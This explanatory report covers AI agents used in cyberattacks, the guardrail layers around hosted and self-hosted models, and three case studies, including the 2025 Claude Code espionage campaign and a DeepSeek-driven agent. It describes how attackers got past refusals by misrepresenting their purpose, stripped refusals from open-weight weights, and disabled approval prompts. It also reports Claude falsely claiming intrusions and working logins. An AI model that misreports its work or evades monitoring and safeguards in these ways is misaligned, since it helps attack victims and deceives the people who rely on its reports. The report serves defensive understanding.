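# AI agents in cyberattacks: weakly guarded models, self-hosting and the security review of internal deployments

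## How attack agents work and where guardrails sit

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain computer systems. Attackers use them for work that used to require skilled people: finding targets, breaking into their networks, moving around inside and copying data out.

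Guardrails depend heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through the provider's service, so the provider can monitor what they do and cut them off. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the billions of numbers known as weights) that anyone can download, run and modify. A model is self-hosted when users run a copy on hardware or cloud servers they control, where no model provider monitors its use. A hospital may self-host a model to keep patient records in the building, while an attacker may do so to avoid being monitored.

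Guardrails are the measures, inside a model or around it, that keep it from helping with harmful tasks. When a model moves from a provider's computers to a user's own, some guardrails disappear and others stay. Knowing how an agent works makes it easier to see which.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called an agent framework connects it to tools, memory and instructions and sets what it may do without approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a cycle in which the model repeatedly plans, reasons and uses tools until it has completed a real task.

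A technician might ask an agent to list the company laptops that lack last month's security update and draft a reminder to their owners. The framework passes this goal to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model writes a short plan, then requests a lookup in the equipment inventory. The framework runs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the inventory leaves out one branch office, the model can next request that office's own records, although nobody told it to look there. The loop ends when the reminder is ready, a time or cost limit is reached, or a person stops it.

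The detour to the branch office shows how an agent differs from older automation. Security researchers have automated attacks for years. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, in which programs found and exploited software flaws by themselves. But the agents of that period relied on predefined rules and adapted poorly to situations their developers had not foreseen. A language model applies general knowledge to unfamiliar situations and can choose its next step based on the last result.

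The laptop example also shows why guardrails are hard to get right. A company that lists which of its own machines lack an update is doing routine maintenance, while a stranger who makes the same list is finding ways to break in. The tools, the steps and even the wording may be the same in both cases. The difference is whether the person has permission, and the model usually has no sure way to check that.

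### The stages of an attack

Security analysts break an attack into stages, which makes it easier to see whose work the agent is doing. The best numbers come from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

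**Reconnaissance** is the search for targets and their weaknesses before a break-in. Analysts used to do this slowly by hand. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) reports that an agent can read and summarise a company's website, job advertisements, technical documentation, supplier relationships and leaked passwords. The paper concludes that smaller firms, which once had some protection because they were too unimportant to research, can now be targeted too because an automated campaign can research them with almost no effort.

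**Entry** needs a programmer to write malware, or a writer to compose an email that tricks an employee into giving the attacker access. Attackers already commonly use AI at this stage. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware.

**Movement inside the network** is more demanding for an intruder, who must quickly learn which accounts exist on an unfamiliar system, what each can access and which machines connect to others. This used to require experienced people. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used AI for it, but the trend is toward more such use. Over the year, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for deceptive emails fell by 8.6%. Experience also matters less than it used to. The least skilled attackers in the set used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

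**Data theft** leaves attackers with more material than they want to read themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage group that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic considers the group's methods consistent with Russian state intelligence. People still chose the targets and reviewed the output, which is roughly how the work was divided across the operations in the report.

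Agents have changed the speed of attacks as well as the labour involved. One criminal group that Anthropic tracked went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google's threat analysts describe a campaign in which agents helped to collect login details on a mass scale, from start to finish in under six hours.

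Agents can run more of an attack alone than they could earlier this year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost their place in an operation and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help. By September, Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its new report. The company had selected its most notable cases, so that finding does not describe attacks in general. A larger limitation is that Anthropic can only study attackers it caught using its own hosted models. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware leave nothing in any provider's records, and nobody has a comparable count of them.

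### Four layers of guardrails

The model is the core of an agent, but Xu and colleagues stress that an agent has other parts. Guardrails can therefore go in several places, which different people control.

| Layer | Who operates it | What it can stop | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer, before release | Requests that the model recognises as harmful | It comes along with the weights, but whoever holds them can undo it |
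| Provider-side safeguards | The company that hosts the model | Harmful requests and answers, suspicious patterns of use, banned customers | They stay behind on the provider's computers |
| Permissions in the agent framework | Whoever runs the agent | Actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file | They still work, but the person running the agent sets them |
| Deployer controls | The organisation that runs the model | Use by outsiders, access to data beyond a person's job, misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed | None exist until the organisation builds them |

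Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. It is the only layer built into the weights, so it is especially important for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. This view has some credibility because the framework comes partly from Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models.

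Refusal training is also fragile. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, considers refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that its testers met little resistance from recent open-weight models. Attackers don't each need the skill to remove refusals because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can publish an altered copy that ordinary users can download.

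Attackers can get past refusals in hosted models too. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers bypassed the safeguards of leading models about half the time when they had ten attempts. Providers therefore add filters, monitoring and account bans. Google, for example, protects its hosted Gemini models with classifiers (separate programs that flag harmful content) and protections inside the model, and it disables the accounts of malicious users.

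A provider can see patterns across a customer's messages. A question about how a certain kind of server works is innocent enough on its own, but the provider can notice when the same customer asks it about forty different companies in one night. It can also limit how fast a customer sends requests, investigate abuse, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and adds that a developer loses all of them over a copy that someone has downloaded.

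The difference between hosted and open-weight models is clearest when a developer wants to withdraw one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work.

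Permissions in the agent framework limit the agent's actions. In the laptop example, the framework might let the agent read the inventory freely but hold the reminder until the technician approves it. It can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it cannot post to the internet or edit files elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues recommend human approval where mistakes would do serious harm, but warn that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. A technician who approves fifty steps a day may start approving them without reading them.

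Attackers, by contrast, choose or write the framework themselves and want it to wait for approval as seldom as possible. Anthropic's study of the 832 accounts found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a weak indicator of how dangerous that attacker was. The software around the model was a better and more lasting indicator. Higher-risk attackers built frameworks that let the model run one stage after another with minimal human input.

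Deployer controls are the access rules, tool permissions, filters and logs that an organisation adds around a model it runs. They overlap with the framework's permissions, but a framework limits only the agent that runs on it, while a rule on the model server applies to everyone who connects, whatever software they use. The organisation can inspect and record the model's inputs and outputs, flag unusual behaviour and shut the system down.

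Casper and colleagues note that a developer can supply filters with an open-weight model, but that people with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Access here has to mean control over the machine running the model. An administrator, or an intruder who has obtained an administrator's rights, can remove the filter, but an employee who can only send requests to the company's model cannot.

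### Who runs the model

"Open-weight" describes how a developer released a model, not where a particular copy is running, and reports of attacks often confuse the two. A report that hackers used an open-weight model could refer to any of the following situations, and different people could have stopped the attack in each.

*The attacker uses the model through its developer's service.* Developers of open-weight models commonly sell hosted access too. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, customers then got access through Z.AI's service, and Z.AI released the weights only after that. An attacker who uses such a service has an account, sends every request through the provider's computers and can quickly lose access. If nothing stops the attacker, the weakness is in the provider's monitoring, not in the public release of the weights.

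When attackers host the model themselves, there is no provider account to ban. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Google's analysts had observed suspected activity of this kind by a group with alleged links to China. The group was reportedly running open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where its requests did not pass through any commercial provider's monitoring. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power, which gives attackers a reason to steal it. The owner of the cloud account may notice the bill, but otherwise defenders have to catch the attack at the target.

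*An organisation hosts the model and the wrong person uses it.* That person may be an insider with a valid login. Access rules will let an insider through, so protection depends on limiting what the agent's tools can reach and on someone reading the logs. An intruder may also use the model, sometimes without a login, because some organisations run exposed model servers, which strangers can reach over the internet. Using someone else's model or model account without permission, at the owner's expense, is called LLMjacking. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) reports on an agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The organisation that owns the server is a victim in these attacks, but it is also the only party that can shut the server down.

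### One request, two deployments

The technician's laptop request is harmless, so it should pass every check. Tracing its route shows which checks exist.

With a hosted model, the technician signs in to the company's assistant. The company's access rules allow IT staff to use it, and a log records the request. The agent framework adds its tool descriptions and sends the text to the provider under the company's account. The provider checks that the account is in good standing and within its limits, and a classifier scans the text. The model does not refuse the request and returns a call to read the inventory, which may pass through another filter. The framework, on the company's side, allows the lookup and sends the inventory data to the provider in the next turn of the loop, through the same checks. When the reminder is finished, the framework waits for the technician to approve it.

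Now the company runs an open-weight model on its own server. The sign-in, the log and the framework's permissions can stay the same, and the model still has whatever refusal training its copy came with. But everything between the framework and the model is gone. No outside company checks the account or compares this session with thousands of others, and no classifier reads the text unless the company has installed one. The technician gets the same reminder as before, and nothing in ordinary use reveals that a check is missing, which is itself a problem.

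Suppose the company has also left the model server open to the internet. A stranger can then send requests directly to the server, bypassing the assistant and its sign-in. The framework's permissions do not apply either, because the stranger uses their own framework. The company may believe it still has three layers of protection, but only the model's refusal training applies to these requests.

### Why organisations host models themselves

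Self-hosting can still be a reasonable choice despite these risks. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons organisations adopt open-weight models, and observes that many of them neglect the risks. AISI lists similar benefits but also warns about misuse.

Privacy is the simplest reason to self-host a model. With a self-hosted model, the inventory in the laptop example never leaves the company. That alone may decide the choice for a hospital or a law firm. A local model also works without a reliable internet connection.

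The cost argument for self-hosting is that the user pays only for computing power. The savings vary, and a large model on expensive hardware is poor value if it sits idle most of the day.

A provider can alter or retire a hosted model, and a company that has spent months testing a process with one version may have to start again. A downloaded copy stays the same until the people running it change it. If someone discovers a flaw, they have to install the repair themselves because the developer cannot push it to their copies.

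Organisations can also train an open-weight model further for a language that the big companies neglect, or for specialised work such as legal drafting and medical notes. They need to test it again afterwards, because Tse and colleagues warn that further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even when the data are harmless.

Security teams also have reason to self-host models, because hosted ones can refuse to help investigate an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when Hugging Face, whose platform distributes open-weight models, was investigating a break-in on its own systems. The hosted models it tried refused to help because the evidence contained real attack material. The team finished the analysis on a self-hosted copy of GLM 5.2, which kept the evidence within the company. Hugging Face afterwards advised defenders to keep a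 self-hosted model, vetted in advance, for work that hosted models refuse, but it did not ask providers to drop their safeguards.

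## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. Investigators concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic published their account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

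The case is a useful baseline because the attackers used a hosted model with full guardrails, unlike operators who later chose less guarded models. Claude Code runs on the user's machine but sends every model request through Anthropic's computers.

### The targets and the accusation

The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at four at most. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakenly gives 30, the number of organisations targeted, as the number breached.

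Anthropic has not named the targets. It told the Journal that the group had not breached the US government, but it would not say whether the group had tried to.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its report does not explain why. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave similar reasons under oath at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He added that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including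 lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

China rejects the accusation. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, had not read the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story republished by The Star.

The working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could keep Chinese hours on purpose. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it, so outsiders cannot judge how close the match is.

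Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model that no American company was monitoring. Saade therefore suspected that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. There is no public evidence for either theory. Later descriptions are also more cautious about who was responsible, including Anthropic's own reference in September 2026 to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

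### How operators and model divided the work

The operators built an agent framework that split each intrusion into tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The framework relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools. The operators got past Claude's refusal training by misrepresenting their purpose. According to Klein, once the framework was running, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

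Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time | Gave general directions and reviewed the findings |
| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Looked for ways in, wrote code to test them and reported back | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
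| 4. Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to copy out |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole operation | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

People made the decisions that committed the group to a course of action: whether to attack a target after scouting it, whether to use stolen logins to go further into the network, and which data to take and keep. In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign had perhaps four to six such decision points.

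These decisions took little time. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, break in and look around, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator's part took five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work and people the other 10–20%. The figure is hard to interpret because the full report applies it to "tactical" work, the shorter post to the campaign as a whole, and Graham's written testimony to the campaign's tasks. It does not seem to be a share of time, because the operator's minutes come to only about 4–5% of the total in the middle of the ranges above.

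The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein described as the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human labour. A group that reuses its framework against 30 targets needs less of that labour per target, but it still needs people who can build one. The estimate therefore describes how the operation ran after skilled people had set it up, and does not mean that an amateur could have done the same with a tenth of the effort.

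Graham said that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team, a comparison Anthropic calls preliminary. That would explain how the group could pursue so many organisations at once. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen described attacks with "little to no human interaction", which goes further than Anthropic's evidence. Klein had already told CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator.

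### What the model got wrong

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told the Journal that Claude also sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not.

If the model wrongly reports during an intrusion that it has a working login, the next tasks depend on access that does not exist. The operators had to check every claimed result, which used up some of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

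Claude's errors also suggest that the approval points were more than a formality. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work. The operators may have wanted to control sensitive decisions anyway, but they also could not rely on Claude's reports. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so it is unclear how much checking each intrusion needed or how many intrusions failed because of Claude's errors.

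### What Anthropic could do as the host

Anthropic's provider-side safeguards detected the campaign, but only after the attacks had begun. Graham testified that the company scans for suspicious activity with several automated systems, including classifiers, and that an alert from one of them led people to investigate immediately. This happened within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic later confirmed.

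Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken so long. Graham replied that the group was well resourced and had worked hard to hide its activity. That is a fair explanation, but two weeks is a long time when an agent can go from a first scan to a break-in within hours.

Over the next ten days, investigators worked out how far the campaign extended. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic could later describe the campaign phase by phase because investigators could review the requests the group had sent to Claude. There was so much data that the team used Claude to help analyse it.

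Banning attackers from a model does not remove them from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams after some intrusions, and those teams would not have needed Claude to keep using it. The victims had to find and close that access themselves, so notifying them mattered at least as much as the bans. A banned group can also try to open new accounts or move to another model. Anthropic gave other AI developers technical details of the attacks so they could look for the same activity on their own services.

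Anthropic also improved its classifiers after the campaign and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the full version of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, reports that the company's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests in real time, such as those for mass data theft, instead of only flagging accounts for later review. A verification programme lets security professionals continue with work that both attackers and defenders do.

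### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers criticised the report within a day of its publication. Most often, they complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report offered nothing to act on and that defenders could already detect the tools it described. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender called the report's claims bold and speculative and objected that Anthropic had not supplied verifiable evidence. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

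In response, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly addresses the complaint. If Beaumont is right that existing defences catch these tools, a public list would have helped defenders only a little. But it would also have let independent researchers look for the campaign in their own data, while private sharing limits that check to organisations Anthropic chose.

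Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted different details about AI's role. She pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output had been. Indicators of compromise would not have provided this information, so Anthropic would have had to publish samples of the model's work, including its failures.

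Other critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. His objection was reasonable at the time but is less convincing now. A month later, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief, described a Stanford test to the same House hearing. On a live network, an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers, and 82% of the weaknesses it reported were real. The test cannot show what Claude did in September 2025, but the agent's performance makes Anthropic's account more plausible, and its error rate resembles the mixture of real and invented findings that Anthropic described.

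Ars Technica also questioned what the automation had achieved, because few intrusions succeeded and the group used familiar tools. Graham conceded in written testimony that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. The low success rate is weaker evidence against the automation's value, because a few successes may be worth the effort if one operator can attack many organisations with a few minutes of attention at a time. There is no comparable campaign without AI, so it is unknown whether a conventional team would have broken into more of the 30 organisations.

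Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that lobbied for them (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Anthropic does have interests here. Its report recommends AI for cyber defence, which the company sells, and Graham used the hearing to ask for government testing of models and tighter controls on exports of AI chips. But Anthropic also disclosed in the report that users talked Claude into espionage and that Claude invented some of its results. These admissions are more credible because they are awkward for a company that sells its model as reliable and safe.

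### How much a provider's records can prove

Anthropic's account is strongest on what passed through its own systems. The company has records of the requests, answers, timing and accounts involved, so it is well placed to establish that someone used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and that Claude performed many of the steps. An outside investigator could not have reconstructed this from the victims' evidence alone.

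The records are less reliable about what happened inside the victims' networks. Anthropic saw those networks mainly through the results the attackers' tools sent back to Claude and through Claude's reports, some of which were false. The investigators' validation of the successful intrusions is therefore important, but Anthropic has not explained how they did it, and confirmation from a victim would be better evidence.

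Claude's logs don't include work that the operators did elsewhere, so Anthropic can see little of it. The operators may have planned intrusions in meetings, tested stolen logins by hand or used another company's model. Any such work would make the 80–90% figure too high for the entire campaign, even if it is accurate for the part that Anthropic could see. Attribution has a similar problem, because account records show how someone connected but not who employed them.

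Outsiders also depend on Anthropic to correct its own mistakes. The shorter post first gave Claude's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Readers could have doubted the first figure, but only Anthropic had the logs needed to correct it. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues added that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets. The original report had not described any of the successful intrusions as attacks on critical infrastructure, and the new study gives no details that would let readers check this.

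Repetition by other organisations does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* closely follows Anthropic's description, including the list of tasks that Claude performed. It attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus" but is not a second investigation. Graham's sworn testimony is somewhat more credible because lying to Congress is a crime, but it also draws on Anthropic's records.

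Anthropic published more of its evidence in a September 2026 report on other attacks. The report includes indicators of compromise and, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO, excerpts of malicious code and of the instructions attackers gave the model.

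## A lone operator's attacks with DeepSeek, reported in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had used an AI agent to find and attack computer systems. The agent ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The agent tried two kinds of target and broke into neither. The hacker also attacked systems by hand, and some of those attacks succeeded.

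Unit 42 read the files on the attacker's own server, including the agent's logs and the configuration of several competing AI tools. Unlike Anthropic in the 2025 espionage case, it had no provider's records, and the little it learned from a provider came from OpenAI.

The operator lives in Zhuhai, in southern China, and claims to be a security researcher. One of the operator's projects is an automated feed that gathers reports of new software weaknesses from 17 sources and uses DeepSeek to pick out the ones an attacker could exploit. Unit 42's researchers told Cybersecurity Dive they believe the operator worked independently of any state.

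### How the agent exposed its operator

The operator used Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework that the AI company Nous Research released in February 2026, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one message, the agent started a file server, a program that lets other computers download files. It shared the operator's entire home directory with the internet, when it should have shared a separate folder containing only the necessary files.

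Unit 42 found attack scripts, target lists, a history of typed commands, access keys for AI services and logs of the agent's sessions. The operator had otherwise been careful, emptying folders of attack tools after use and keeping Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from storing its conversations on the server. An approval step might have caught the agent's mistake, but the operator had set up all four AI tools on the server to act without approval.

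The Codex conversations are missing from the recovered files, and Unit 42 could not read a list of systems attacked in bulk because the operator had deleted it. Unit 42's count of victims is therefore a minimum.

### One instruction and two failed attempts

The account of the agent's attacks comes from the log of a single session on 7 May 2026. The log contains one task from the operator, and Unit 42 could not recover any later instructions. The operator may still have given some, but in its notes the agent explained each change of plan by what it had just found.

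The agent began with a weakness in a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, then used a search service that lists internet-connected devices to find 84 systems running the program. A scan flagged one as vulnerable. The attack failed because it only works if the owner has left the program open to strangers in one of two ways, and this owner had done neither. The agent noted that 84 was a small number, that it could probably break into none of the systems, and that it should look for something more widespread.

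The agent then compared ten families of products by how many systems ran them, and reviewed popular attack code published in 2026. It judged each weakness by its severity, the number of possible targets and how easy it looked to exploit. It chose a workflow-automation program, which companies use to connect their other software. The search service listed 647,017 systems running it worldwide. The agent also took the popularity of the published attack code as a sign that attackers were using it widely, which was poor reasoning because researchers and defenders download such code too.

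The agent concentrated on China, and the number of systems fell quickly at each step.

| Step in the second attempt | Systems |
|---|---|
| Listed in China by the search service | 25,209 |
| Sampled by the agent | about 100 |
| Probed to find out which version they ran | about 40 |
| Running a vulnerable version | 3 |
| Broken into | 0 |

Most of the systems were unreachable or did not respond. One of the three vulnerable systems had three web forms that might have offered a way in, but all of them required a login, and the attack code needed a form that anyone could use. The agent identified this requirement only when it checked the code again, after it had already found its targets. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems and found no open form.

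Both attempts failed for much the same reason: the software was out of date, but its owners had not left it open to strangers. Unit 42 concludes that the attacks failed narrowly, since targets with weaker configurations would have been susceptible. That is true of any single target, but the log contains little evidence of how many such targets exist. If the sample of about 100 systems was representative, the three vulnerable ones would imply roughly 750 among the 25,209, but the agent may not have chosen the sample at random. It is also unknown how many of those 750 would have had an open form. Agents did break into systems in other 2026 campaigns, including one against more than 100 companies' websites and another, described in Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), that used a different open-source framework.

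Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. Unit 42 does not explain this figure, which looks generous because ordinary scanning software can also check 40 systems very quickly. The agent went beyond such software by giving up on a poor target, comparing the alternatives and preparing a different attack, which a person would previously have had to do. It also kept its sample small, probably to save on computing costs, according to Unit 42.

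### What the operator did by hand

Unit 42 lists seven weaknesses for which the operator had collected attack tools. The agent tried to exploit two of them, and the operator worked on the other five by hand. The code for one of those five did not work, and there is no sign that anyone ran it.

All the confirmed compromises came from the manual work. The operator stole data from three organisations through a weakness in their network gateways and ran commands on 11 systems that hosted a data-analysis program. The operator also tried to gain remote control of nine web servers and three gateways for private network connections, but Unit 42 does not confirm that these attempts worked.

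The operator also chose targets more selectively than the agent, which attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately. Over several days, the operator returned to a Malaysian government body, adjusted the attack and began hiding where the connection came from. The operator then searched the stolen data for session cookies, which keep a user logged in. Anyone who copies a valid cookie may be able to enter the system as that user.

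Unit 42's best-known number, more than 460 targets, includes both the agent's attempts and the manual attacks. The agent's first attempt involved 84 systems and its second about 100, which together make up less than half of the total if Unit 42 counted them all as targets.

Several accounts overstate what the agent did. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) treats all 460 targets as part of an autonomous campaign and attributes the three data thefts to the agent. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) says the hacker used DeepSeek to compromise systems autonomously, but an explanation further down the page correctly states that the autonomous attacks failed and the manual ones succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*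 has a similar conflict between its opening and its list of attacks.

Unit 42 may have caused some of this confusion. In its summary, it credits the agent's research with leading to all seven weaknesses, but a table later in the report marks five of them as manual. Cybersecurity Dive distinguished the agent's work from the manual work, as did *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas. However, the Texas account counts only three confirmed victims and leaves out the 11 systems on which the operator ran commands.

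The "manual" attacks may still have involved AI. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders used for developing attack code, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Without the conversations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Codex helped write any of that code. The files do support the narrower conclusion that a person chose and directed the attacks that worked.

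### The same framework at Thailand's finance ministry

Files on a second exposed server, in Hong Kong, show Hermes Agent being used at a later stage of an intrusion. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko describe the 585 files, which they found between 9 and 13 July. The operator had turned off the framework's approval prompts, as the operator in Zhuhai had.

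Five of the files record the agent examining machines inside the ministry, looking for ways to gain administrator rights, and searching folders of staff assessments and personnel records that went back to 2012. Few of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study had used AI at this stage, and the agent in the Unit 42 case never reached it.

Hunt.io could not establish how the attackers first entered the network, so there is no evidence that the agent gained the initial access. The server also held stolen passwords, custom malware for keeping access, and scripts written for the ministry's own systems. Hunt.io treats all of these as the operator's preparation. The five logs record exploration inside the network but do not cover the entry, the malware or most of the scripts, so they are weak evidence for Hunt.io's description of the attack as largely driven by the agent.

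The researchers found no sign that data had left the ministry. They have low-to-medium confidence that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language well. They notified the Thai authorities on 15 July. The ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion and did not answer questions from The Record for its article *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.

Unit 42 argues that agents create a new risk for attackers because they leave behind evidence that manual work would not, and the Thai case supports this. Hunt.io searched for similar agent records that users of the Hermes framework had left open to the internet and got 575 results. Hermes is popular, so many of these may come from legitimate work, but investigators can expect to find more attackers this way.

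Hunt.io's report does not name the model the agent used, so the case can't help explain why attackers choose one model over another. The Zhuhai operator's files are much better evidence for that.

### Why the operator used DeepSeek

According to Unit 42, DeepSeek had minimal safety controls, while the safeguards of Western providers "likely" made their models less useful for autonomous attacks, which "likely" led the operator to the most permissive model. *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails* (Callahan, 2026) states without that hedge that the hacker tested Claude, Codex and half a dozen other tools for autonomous hacking and then picked the one with no safety controls.

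The files do not show such a test. The operator's Claude Code history has ten entries across three sessions: checks on which model was running, connection tests and one request to install software. The operator did not ask Claude to attack anything in these entries, so Claude had nothing to refuse. The operator may have deleted other sessions, or decided from Claude's reputation that asking was pointless, but neither would be a comparison of the models.

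The evidence on OpenAI is stronger. The company confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 contacted the company, its systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes is linked to the campaign. If OpenAI has the right account, at least one provider obstructed the operator. But Unit 42 gives no dates for the refusals or the ban, and if they came after the operator had settled on DeepSeek, they were not the reason for that choice.

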